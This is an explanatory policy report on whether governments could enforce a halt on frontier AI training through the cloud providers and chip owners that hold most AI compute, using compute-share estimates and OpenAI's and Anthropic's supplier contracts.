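# Using the concentration of AI computing power among large cloud companies to enforce a halt on frontier training

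## The idea of stopping AI training through cloud providers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. To train one, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. A computation that produces or substantially improves a model is called a training run. The result is the model's weights, a file of numbers that far smaller machines can then use to answer requests, which is called inference. Five American companies own roughly seven-tenths of the world's AI processing capacity, or compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic train mostly on machines they rent. A government that wanted to stop frontier training might therefore give its orders to the companies that own the machines.

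A halt here means a government order that stops training runs above a set size, measured in total arithmetic operations (FLOP), but lets companies keep running their existing models. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. People who disagree about whether a halt would be wise can still agree on whether it could be enforced.

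### Why training is easier to stop than inference

The chips in a training run work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so with present methods they must be close together and connected by fast links. The total compute of a run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run, so a developer with half the chips needs twice the time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% of peak speed.

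Hardware on that scale has properties that data and algorithms lack. It is detectable, because nobody acquires or powers tens of thousands of advanced chips unnoticed. It is excludable, because an owner can withhold a physical object from a particular user, and it is quantifiable. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) adds a fourth property, the small number of companies that make the chips and house them.

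Inference needs almost none of the concentrated computing power that training does. Peter Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few. The weights of the largest openly released models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training also scatters copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a developer that deleted a model could not prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. An order that arrives before a training run finishes has to reach only a few large sites, while a later one may have to reach any small cluster that could hold the model.

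Training and inference also look different from outside. Inference clusters need constant internet traffic to serve customers, while training clusters mostly read data stored on site. That difference would let a halt spare existing services, though Barnett notes that it may blur because "reasoning" models become more capable by computing for longer when used, without further training.

### Who could stop a run

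Several parties stand between a chip factory and a finished model, and each controls something different.

| Party | What it controls | What it could do to a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The supply of new chips | Very little, since installed chips keep working |
| Chip owner | Title to the hardware and the terms of any lease | Reclaim the machines or decline to renew, as the contract allows |
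| Data-centre operator | The building, cooling, physical access and incoming cables | Disconnect the machines |
| Cloud provider | Customer accounts, the software that assigns machines, the network between them | Suspend one customer and leave the others running |
| Developer | Code, training data and saved copies of the model | Stop the run, save its state and perhaps resume it elsewhere |
| Electricity supplier | Power from the grid | Black out the whole site, inference included, unless the site generates its own power |

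One company may have several of these roles. Google owns chips, runs data centres, rents capacity to outsiders and trains its own models. In other cases the roles are divided among four or five companies, and an order to one of them may conflict with its contract with another.

A cloud provider can target a shutdown more precisely than a data-centre operator or an electricity company, which has to act on a building or part of one. The provider controls the network even when a customer rents "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which the customer installs all the software. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a clause the Labour MP proposed for Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covers both kinds of action. It would allow regulations giving a minister power to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems deployed in them, in an emergency.

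A chip maker can quickly cut off the supply of new machines. As Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad, Nvidia reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). Refusing shipments keeps new machines out of a country but doesn't stop a training run on machines already there.

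### The cloud provider as regulator's agent

The idea of governing AI developers through their cloud providers goes back to Heim and his co-authors, who wrote when the US government was first asking cloud companies to report on foreign customers. They modelled it on banks, which governments rely on to keep records, check who their customers are and block illicit transfers. They gave compute providers four comparable roles. They also counted companies that use their data centres only for themselves as providers, so that a developer could not escape oversight by calling its usage internal.

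As securers, providers protect models from theft. This matters for a halt because anyone who steals a trained model's weights can skip training, so enforcement would have to restrict inference instead. As record keepers, providers retain the billing data they already collect on who rented how many chips and for how long. As verifiers, they check a customer's identity (a "know-your-customer" rule in banking), judge whether the customer's work looks like training or inference, and estimate the compute used. They can base the estimate on the bill, multiplying the number of chips rented by their speed and the hours, or on measurements of chip activity, power draw and traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably do all this for very large workloads without reading anyone's code. Providers could not answer more detailed questions this way, such as which data went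 into a model.

The enforcer's role is the one a halt depends on. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The government makes a rule, for example that no provider may supply compute for a run above a given size until the developer shows an approval.
2. Somebody finds a breach. The provider may see it in its own records, or the regulator may learn of it elsewhere, for instance from law enforcement intelligence. The authors keep the finding apart from the penalty, because a provider can act on a finding that it did not make.
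3. The regulator tells the provider, through a formal channel, which customer has broken the rule and what should follow. The provider matches that legal entity to its accounts.
4. The provider slows the work, reduces the number of chips, ends the offending workload or shuts the customer out altogether.
5. The customer appeals, or corrects the fault and applies for approval.

Cutting off a customer's account is the harshest measure, but technically it is among the easiest. The paper rated it "highly feasible" and noted that providers already do it widely. It found that providers could not act against a single model while leaving the rest of the account alone unless they looked at the customer's code or data.

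This proposal was meant for individual offenders under a licensing system, as a complement to rules on developers. A general halt would require less investigation, since the provider would only have to tell large training runs from small ones. But the provider would also have to turn away its largest customers all at once, a much bigger step than suspending one offender's account.

The paper called its proposal a conceptual model that was not ready for implementation. The first gap was legal authority. Under the 2023 executive order, the government could have a provider restrict a foreign customer with a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity. The government had no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later, and the order's powers to restrict customers did not cover domestic developers. The paper said the government would need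 new authority to halt training runs.

Another difficulty arises when the AI developer and the cloud provider are the same company or close partners, because both gain from fast progress and have reason to collude on false reports. The paper proposes outside inspection, protection for whistleblowers and possibly antitrust action, but all of these require the regulator to get involved inside the company, which it had hoped to avoid.

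A developer could also evade a limit by dividing a run among providers so that each sees only a part below the limit, much as money launderers break up deposits. If the run needs C operations and each provider allows at most T, the developer needs at least C/T providers. By one estimate, a new generation of models takes about ten times the compute of the last, so a limit set just above current models would force an evader to find about ten suitable providers. The limit would be much weaker against smaller increases, because a run of twice the limit fits comfortably on three providers. A developer could also train at one provider for a month and then move the partly trained model to another. To catch this, providers would have to monitor the rate at which a customer computes as well as its total, and share information with competitors, which raises antitrust problems.

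Finally, developers can move training abroad. The authors proposed international standards modeled on those against money laundering, perhaps with access to advanced chips reserved for countries that adopt the standards. They gave no detailed legal plan.

### What concentration is worth

On one view, the concentration of computing power already makes a halt technically possible. Providers can ration or cut off compute today, and Heim and colleagues listed the work left for officials, which was to set rules on who may use compute and at what scale, establish channels between regulators and providers, and settle the division of authority. Neither of the 2024 papers argued for a general halt, but the same reasoning applies to one. If a handful of companies within reach of one government control most of the world's AI chips, the obstacle is legal and political. This argument is persuasive about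 the mechanics, since providers routinely suspend accounts. It is less persuasive for a halt that has to last for years, or for chips that these companies don't control.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that concentration helps now but that the opportunity may not last. The halt he describes would require much more than orders to cloud companies. States would prohibit training above a compute threshold and bring all AI clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory, install monitoring that can distinguish training from inference, and restrict research that makes the threshold easier to evade. Each state would let the others verify its compliance, since a dangerous model trained anywhere would threaten everyone. Inference on existing models would continue. If states did not trust the monitoring,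 they might as a last resort power the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, though this would stop inference too.

Barnett urges haste because the absolute amount of compute outside control could grow large enough for a dangerous training run even if the large data centres keep most of the chips. He also cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute required for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. To keep the same capability out of reach, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall after one year to about 3 × 10^25 at the slow end of that range, and to less than 2 × 10^24 at the fast end. Techniques for training across scattered small clusters would weaken the limit further. He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked hardware as difficult to reverse, and he doubts that anyone would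 recognise the point of no return in time. The estimates of algorithmic progress also vary too widely for anyone to say how long a halt could still be enforced this way.

Others would send the order to the developer instead of the cloud provider. The developer knows which computation is the training run, can stop it cleanly, and remains bound whether it owns its machines or rents them from several companies. The US government took this route in June 2026, in a case about access to models rather than training. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled them for everyone. According to Digital Policy Alert, the order took effect on 12 June and was withdrawn on 30 June. The government did not publish the text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations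 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The episode is decent evidence that a developer will comply quickly with an order. However, outsiders can easily check that a public product has been withdrawn, whereas a regulator with no other source would have to take the developer's word that a training run inside a data centre had stopped.

The case for targeting chip makers instead of cloud companies is that chip factories are harder to conceal than data centres. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a LessWrong essay that calls for a full halt to the production and sale of new AI chips, argues that "It is easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab." Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would combine production limits and a global chip registry with controls inside the chips, such as a built-in cap on operations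 or a licence that the chip needs to keep working. They concede that the hardware controls are not all ready to deploy. Market figures give some support to targeting chip makers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds that models and cloud are the least concentrated end of the chain. Three of the largest data-centre companies hold 63% of cloud infrastructure, and the standard concentration index is 1,410, below the 1,800 at which a market counts as highly concentrated. But those figures describe cloud infrastructure in general, and a halt depends on who holds the AI chips. The essay's claim that data centres are easy to hide is also true only of small sites, such as those with a few hundred chips, since a site with 100,000 is hard to conceal.

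Other writers see concentration mainly as a source of power over regulators. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes compute as monopolised at key points and argues that this pushes cloud companies to protect their dominance, even by releasing products too early. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that disputes over data-centre sites distract from the companies' political and financial influence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that the advantage is self-reinforcing, because compute yields better models, which attract customers, whose revenue buys more compute. It adds that researchers without such machines cannot test the companies' claims. A government that also lacked them would be asking firms to enforce a halt without being able to check their technical claims easily.

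Barnett shares part of this worry, since he expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, but his advice would strengthen the companies whose dominance troubles AI Now. He would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer those buyers to remote cloud access, because a few large sites are easier to track. Heim and colleagues likewise warned that compliance costs could entrench the hyperscalers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which the records and sanctions that let a provider enforce a state's export controls could also serve a shared public pool of compute under different governance. This proposal concerns who should direct the providers and would not reduce their size.

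Much of this disagreement depends on facts that differ between companies and countries, which four questions can help identify. Which party can actually stop a training run without the developer's consent? Which law applies to that party, and does it permit an order to stop training or only a demand for information? How quickly could the party act, given that a large run may last about three months? And would the halt miss chips under another owner, runs split to stay below the limit, work moved abroad, or models that have already been trained?

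## How much AI compute the largest companies own, and what the rest could train

The seven-tenths figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI chips, data centres and models. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025. In late November 2026, the published series still ended with that quarter, because the data for early 2026 were not final when Epoch did the analysis.

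Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so the 71% figure is estimated from indirect evidence. A government using this figure to plan a halt would need to know how reliable it is, how many chips make up the other 29%, and whether those chips would be enough for a frontier training run.

### How Epoch AI arrives at 71%

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them all to equivalents of Nvidia's H100. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The TPUv7, a chip Google designs for itself, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is only a rough guide to how much useful work a chip does, which varies with the task.

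According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then works out who bought them. Nvidia, whose chips supply most of the world's AI compute, has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among companies using financial analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google's parent company at 5.6%.

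The institute then checks the result against the companies' reported investment. Meta's investment grew quickly in 2025. If its share of Nvidia's sales had stayed the same, chips would have made up a smaller part of that investment than before, which seems unlikely during an AI building programme. The institute therefore raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11% to about 13%.

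Large buyers also pay less per chip. If the hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at about 50% and d between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than average. The estimate includes this correction.

By this estimate, the five companies own around 60% of all Nvidia compute. Their share of all AI compute is higher because the institute assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. The total for the five is probably more reliable than the figure for any one of them, because Nvidia discloses roughly what its largest customers spend together, and only outside analysts estimate how that spending divides among them.

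Epoch AI originally put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. According to its *Changelog* (2026), it later found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. Correcting this probably explains most of the change in the estimate, because lowering the total from 21 million to 20 million raises a two-thirds share to 70%.

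The share may not keep rising. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the five companies accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of TPUs to own outright. Epoch AI calculated that a year's deliveries might come to about 600,000 chips, or nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Its usual method would have counted those chips as Google's.

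### Smuggled chips, shared sites and machines not yet running

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for Nvidia compute that Chinese customers bought officially is 400,000, so the smuggled stock may well be larger. Epoch AI notes that its smuggling estimate is somewhat higher than those of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, though the ranges overlap. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

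Smuggling has little effect on the 71%. The count starts from Nvidia's sales, so it already includes smuggled chips, most of which seem to have passed through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia. But smuggling does affect who could switch the chips off, because up to 8% of the world's compute may be in China but recorded as sold elsewhere.

Shared ownership is a bigger problem for a halt than for a market study, because an official has to address an order to a legal entity, and the company named in Epoch AI's data may not be the legal owner. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal or financial tests, and some of the machines belong partly to outside investors or to a company set up for a single project. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing hardware, while the data-centre developer Crusoe and the investment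 firm Blue Owl own or part-own the site.

Who owns a chip doesn't determine where it is. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a separate estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The hyperscalers' 71% share is close to the US share only by coincidence, because it includes any chips that Microsoft runs in Europe and excludes any that a smaller company runs in Texas.

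Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and weeks or months may pass before the chips are used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips typically start running one quarter after sale, about 16 million were running by then. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were. That would leave between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents that had been sold but could not yet be used for training.

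### Who uses the chips

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta own a great deal of hardware, but their AI laboratories share it with advertising systems and, at Google, with cloud customers. The estimates below, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover the computing power each developer used for research, training and inference in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

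| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is well supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this into a number of chips by dividing it by the power consumption of the models Nvidia was selling at the time. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year, is 1.64 million chips.

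The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes mainly from a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap. The wide intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory reflect uncertainty about how their parent companies divide their machines.

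In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Its median estimates, published in September, add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 31% of all the chips sold by the end of 2025. As a share of the chips running by then, it is 38% if chips took one quarter to go from sale to use, and 51% if they took two. The five developers' share was therefore probably under half, though a long enough delay would put it slightly over.

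The companies that own most of the compute use most of it for things other than training frontier models. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and recommendation systems use much of Meta's. If a government had the five owners switch off their chips, it would also stop a great deal of work unrelated to frontier models. To halt only frontier training, the owners would have to identify the few customers and internal teams that do it.

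Even a frontier developer uses only part of its compute for training. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A halt that allowed inference to continue would have left OpenAI running about 870,000 H100-equivalents. The cloud providers would have to ensure that nobody used those machines for training, so some of the enforcement problem concerns compute within the 71%.

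All these figures are quickly becoming outdated. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

### What the other 29% could train

If the five hyperscalers own 71% of about 20 million H100-equivalents, everyone else owns about 5.8 million, more than three times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Whether that is a lot depends on how much compute a frontier training run uses.

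The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers of closed models publish little about their training, so larger runs may exist. To find how many chips a run of that size would occupy, assume the following:

- The run lasts 90 days without interruption, which is about 7.8 million seconds.
- Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. This is about a fifth of the H100's 8-bit peak, which is 1.98 × 10^15.
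- Every chip is an H100 or its equivalent, and the chips are connected well enough to work on one model.

One chip then completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 5 × 10^26 would need roughly 160,000 chips, or 2.8% of the 5.8 million that the hyperscalers don't own. The result depends on the assumed speed. Heim and colleagues' figure of 60,000 H100 chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP implies a little over half as much useful work per chip. At that rate, this run would need 300,000 chips, which is still only about 5% of the 5.8 million.

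A halt that reached every chip the five companies own would therefore leave enough hardware elsewhere, in theory, for about 36 runs the size of Grok 4's. But nobody controls all 5.8 million. The table divides that total using Epoch AI's figures for individual owners and its estimate, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025.

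| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | 852,000 |
| SpaceX, through xAI | about 550,000 |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 120,000 |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1 million |
| Chips smuggled into China | 300,000 to 1.6 million |
| Everyone else (what is left of the 5.8 million) | about 1.7 to 3 million |

The last row includes dozens of smaller neoclouds and many sovereign AI projects. Some machines probably belong to both categories, since private companies often own the hardware in government-sponsored projects. The institute has no full breakdown of this group.

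CoreWeave, SpaceX and Tesla are American, so the US government could send its order to them as well as to the hyperscalers. The order would then reach almost 79% of the world's compute with only eight recipients, but it would leave out about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, or 26 times what the example needs. Chinese companies own at least a million of those.

Many of the 5.8 million chips outside the hyperscalers would be hard to obtain for a training run. Some were not yet running. If the hyperscalers' share of working chips is the same as their share of chips sold, the other owners had 4.6 million working chips assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use, or 3.5 million assuming two quarters. The working chips already have customers, many on long contracts, and Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30% in 2026 as supply tightened. Anyone who wanted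 160,000 chips for three months would have to outbid or displace the current users.

They would also need the chips in one place, at least with present methods. In Epoch AI's records, no known data centre passed 160,000 H100-equivalents until February 2025, when xAI's Colossus 1 reached 200,000. The Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has grown to about 700,000 at a capital cost of about $35 billion. At the same cost per unit, a site with the 160,000 needed for the example would cost about $8 billion. CoreWeave owns more than enough chips in total, but they are spread over many buildings. SpaceX plainly had the means, since it had trained Grok 4. Most owners in the last row of the table could not have done a run like this at the end of 2025.

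That protection weakens as the total grows. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so it was nearly 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Even if the hyperscalers' share was no higher then than the 63% of early 2024, everyone else owned only about 2.5 million. By the end of 2025 everyone else owned 5.8 million, more than double that amount, even though their share of the total had fallen.

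This can continue for years. According to Epoch AI, the amount of new compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of what all makers combined had sold by the end of 2025. Barnett argued that the important figure for a halt is the absolute amount of compute outside the reach of an order, and that amount can grow even while the hyperscalers' share rises.

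Compute use may instead become more concentrated, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, the two start with 20% of the world's compute, grow 33% faster than the total each year, and use about 80% within five years. That would leave much less for a training run elsewhere, but it would help a halt only if the two companies' compute stayed with a few providers. Epoch AI also doubts that the growth rates behind the projection can last.

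### How the requirement changes over time

The figure of 160,000 chips also holds only for now, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the number needed. The next table shows the example after one year of progress at each end of Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year, which comes from three works published between 2024 and 2026.

| | At the start | After a year, slow end (3×) | After a year, fast end (60×) |
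|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Chips needed for 90 days | 160,000 | about 53,000 | about 2,700 |
| Share of the 5.8 million | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Days needed on 160,000 chips | 90 | 30 | 1.5 |

At the slow end of the range, a run still needs a large data centre, and an official who learned of it would have weeks to act. At the fast end, a few thousand chips would be enough, and the run would fall below even the EU AI Act's threshold. With 160,000 chips, that run would take a day and a half, which is probably too short for anyone to draft an order to stop it. The two ends differ by a factor of 20 after one year and, if the rates hold, by a factor of 400 after two.

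The calculation assumes that the improvements reach whoever is training outside the halt. If the leading developers discovered most of them and stopped publishing, or stopped looking, progress elsewhere might be slower. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months, and the table shows why. Enforcing such restrictions differs from enforcing limits on chips, and cloud providers could do little to help.

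The example also concerns a model that already exists, while a halt is mainly supposed to prevent better ones, which take more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After one more year of that growth, a training run would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Without any algorithmic progress, that would take some 800,000 chips, nearly everything CoreWeave owned. With a year of progress, the same model would take about 270,000 chips at the slow end of the estimates and 13,000 at the fast end. So the leftover compute threatens even a halt meant only to stop the next generation of models, but how soon depends heavily on which estimate of progress is right.

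Developers may also learn to spread a training run over several sites. Smaller owners could then pool their machines, and a rule that applied only to large sites could miss the run. Barnett considers this one of the main ways a dangerous model could come out of small, unmonitored clusters. Governments could lower the size threshold, but they would then have to track many more sites, and more intrusively.

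Distributed training and algorithmic progress each make the other a bigger problem for enforcing a halt, since a run that needs fewer chips is also easier to split across sites. Frontier companies and smaller groups both still publish research on training across sites. Barnett doesn't say how large a model anyone has trained this way, so his paper is better evidence that the problem is growing than of how large it is now.

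## OpenAI and Anthropic as tenants of several cloud providers

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while the other large frontier developers mostly own theirs. A halt enforced through cloud providers is therefore most likely to work on these two companies. But both have been adding suppliers quickly, and Anthropic has begun to lease chips outside the usual cloud arrangement.

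### Who supplies each company

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so the sizes of its contracts come from suppliers' filings and company announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a newsletter tally dated 14 November, puts the total for OpenAI's contracts at $730.4 billion. It combines Amazon's contracts with both developers into a single sum of $248 billion. Subtracting the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised Amazon leaves $138 billion for OpenAI. The dates for Oracle come from Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI «κλείδωσε» συμβόλαιο $300 δισ. με την Oracle*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report, and the details for the chip maker Cerebras come from Sowa's *Gigant zmienia strategię. Nowa faza rozwoju*.

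| OpenAI's supplier | Published size | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | First used in summer 2024; main contract runs five years from 2027 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | October 2025 |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | Signed a contract in February 2026 |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | Cerebras is to supply 750 megawatts by 2028 |
| Google | Not published | 2025 |

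Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon hold 94% of the total. Public documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel those three companies' contracts.

Much more is known about Anthropic, which filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Most of the terms below come from that filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Epoch AI reported the CoreWeave deal.

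| Anthropic's supplier | Published size | Term | When Anthropic may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
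| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only on a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | On a similar breach, or for machines not delivered |
| Nscale, a neocloud | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda, a neocloud | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a building in time |
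| AMD (chips) | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 | Only on a similar breach by AMD |
| CoreWeave | Not published | Added in April 2026 | Not published |

Anthropic also expects to take TPU capacity worth $125–150 billion from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031. Published totals for its commitments range from $518 billion to about $900 billion because they draw on different drafts and count different things. The highest total comes from an amended filing of 10 November. About half of it, an estimated $451.2 billion, is future payments on leases that hadn't started by the end of September.

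In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had three main cloud suppliers between them. OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Heim and colleagues recorded Amazon and Google as Anthropic's partners. They now have contracts with nine providers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave supply both, Oracle and Cerebras supply OpenAI but not Anthropic, and SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda supply Anthropic but not OpenAI. Some of these contracts have barely begun. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft start in November 2026, and Nscale bills only as it delivers.

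New suppliers can also become large quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the value of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX at nearly $45 billion in May. By late September the figure had risen to $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A month later it was $120.5 billion. A list of recipients drawn up in April would have missed one of Anthropic's biggest suppliers.

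### Reaching all the suppliers at once

A very large training run can take place at a single site, though developers have spread some runs over several data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site and called the run its largest so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). To stop that run, a government would have needed to reach only the companies behind one site.

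The other suppliers matter because the developer could resume a halted run with one of them. Developers regularly save the state of a run, and the saved copy is small enough to move. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. A full training state is several times larger, because the training software keeps extra numbers for every weight, but even ten terabytes would take a little over two hours. The developer would then need a large group of connected chips at the second provider. It could take them from inference, but it would have to turn customers away.

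Changing the type of chip is harder than moving the file, since Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs need different software. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work across all three, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report by Fortune. This suggests that a provider's special hardware is less of an obstacle to leaving than it once was, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic could move a half-finished run from one kind of chip to another.

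The orders would therefore have to take effect at about the same hour, or at least ban each provider from accepting a training run moved from another. With only nine recipients, the government could prepare the orders in advance and serve them together. Four of the orders would cover both developers.

Providers could not use their ordinary contract rights to stop a training run already under way. SpaceX and Anthropic, for example, may each end their agreement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods are over. The example frontier run in the previous section also lasted 90 days, so Anthropic could finish such a run even if SpaceX gave notice on the first day. Stopping the run sooner requires a right to suspend service immediately or a law that overrides the contract.

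Anthropic's leases pose a different problem. To depend less on suppliers that compete with it, Anthropic has a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases the computing equipment while partners provide the land, electricity and daily operation of a data centre. If Anthropic also runs the software that assigns work to the machines, no outside company will have an account to suspend. The site operator could cut the power or the cables, but that would stop inference as well as training. Broadcom leases TPUs to Anthropic and cannot cancel those leases unless there is a default.

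The hyperscalers' share of the contracts is much lower at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $269 billion, or about a third, of the $782–807 billion that Tom's Hardware counts across Anthropic's named deals. If Google supplies all the TPUs planned for 2028 to 2031, the share will be about half. These sums mix minimum payments with upper limits, so they are only a rough guide to where the chips will be. Still, an order limited to the five hyperscalers would cover nearly all of OpenAI's contracted compute but could miss half or more of Anthropic's.

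### What a provider can see when one tenant fills a site

Some sites serve only one developer. Amazon has dedicated its Project Rainier campus in Indiana to training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Anthropic also rents all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. At such a site, the provider knows who the customer is, and all the power the computers draw is for that customer's work. If the provider has to shut down the whole building, it won't cut off anyone else.

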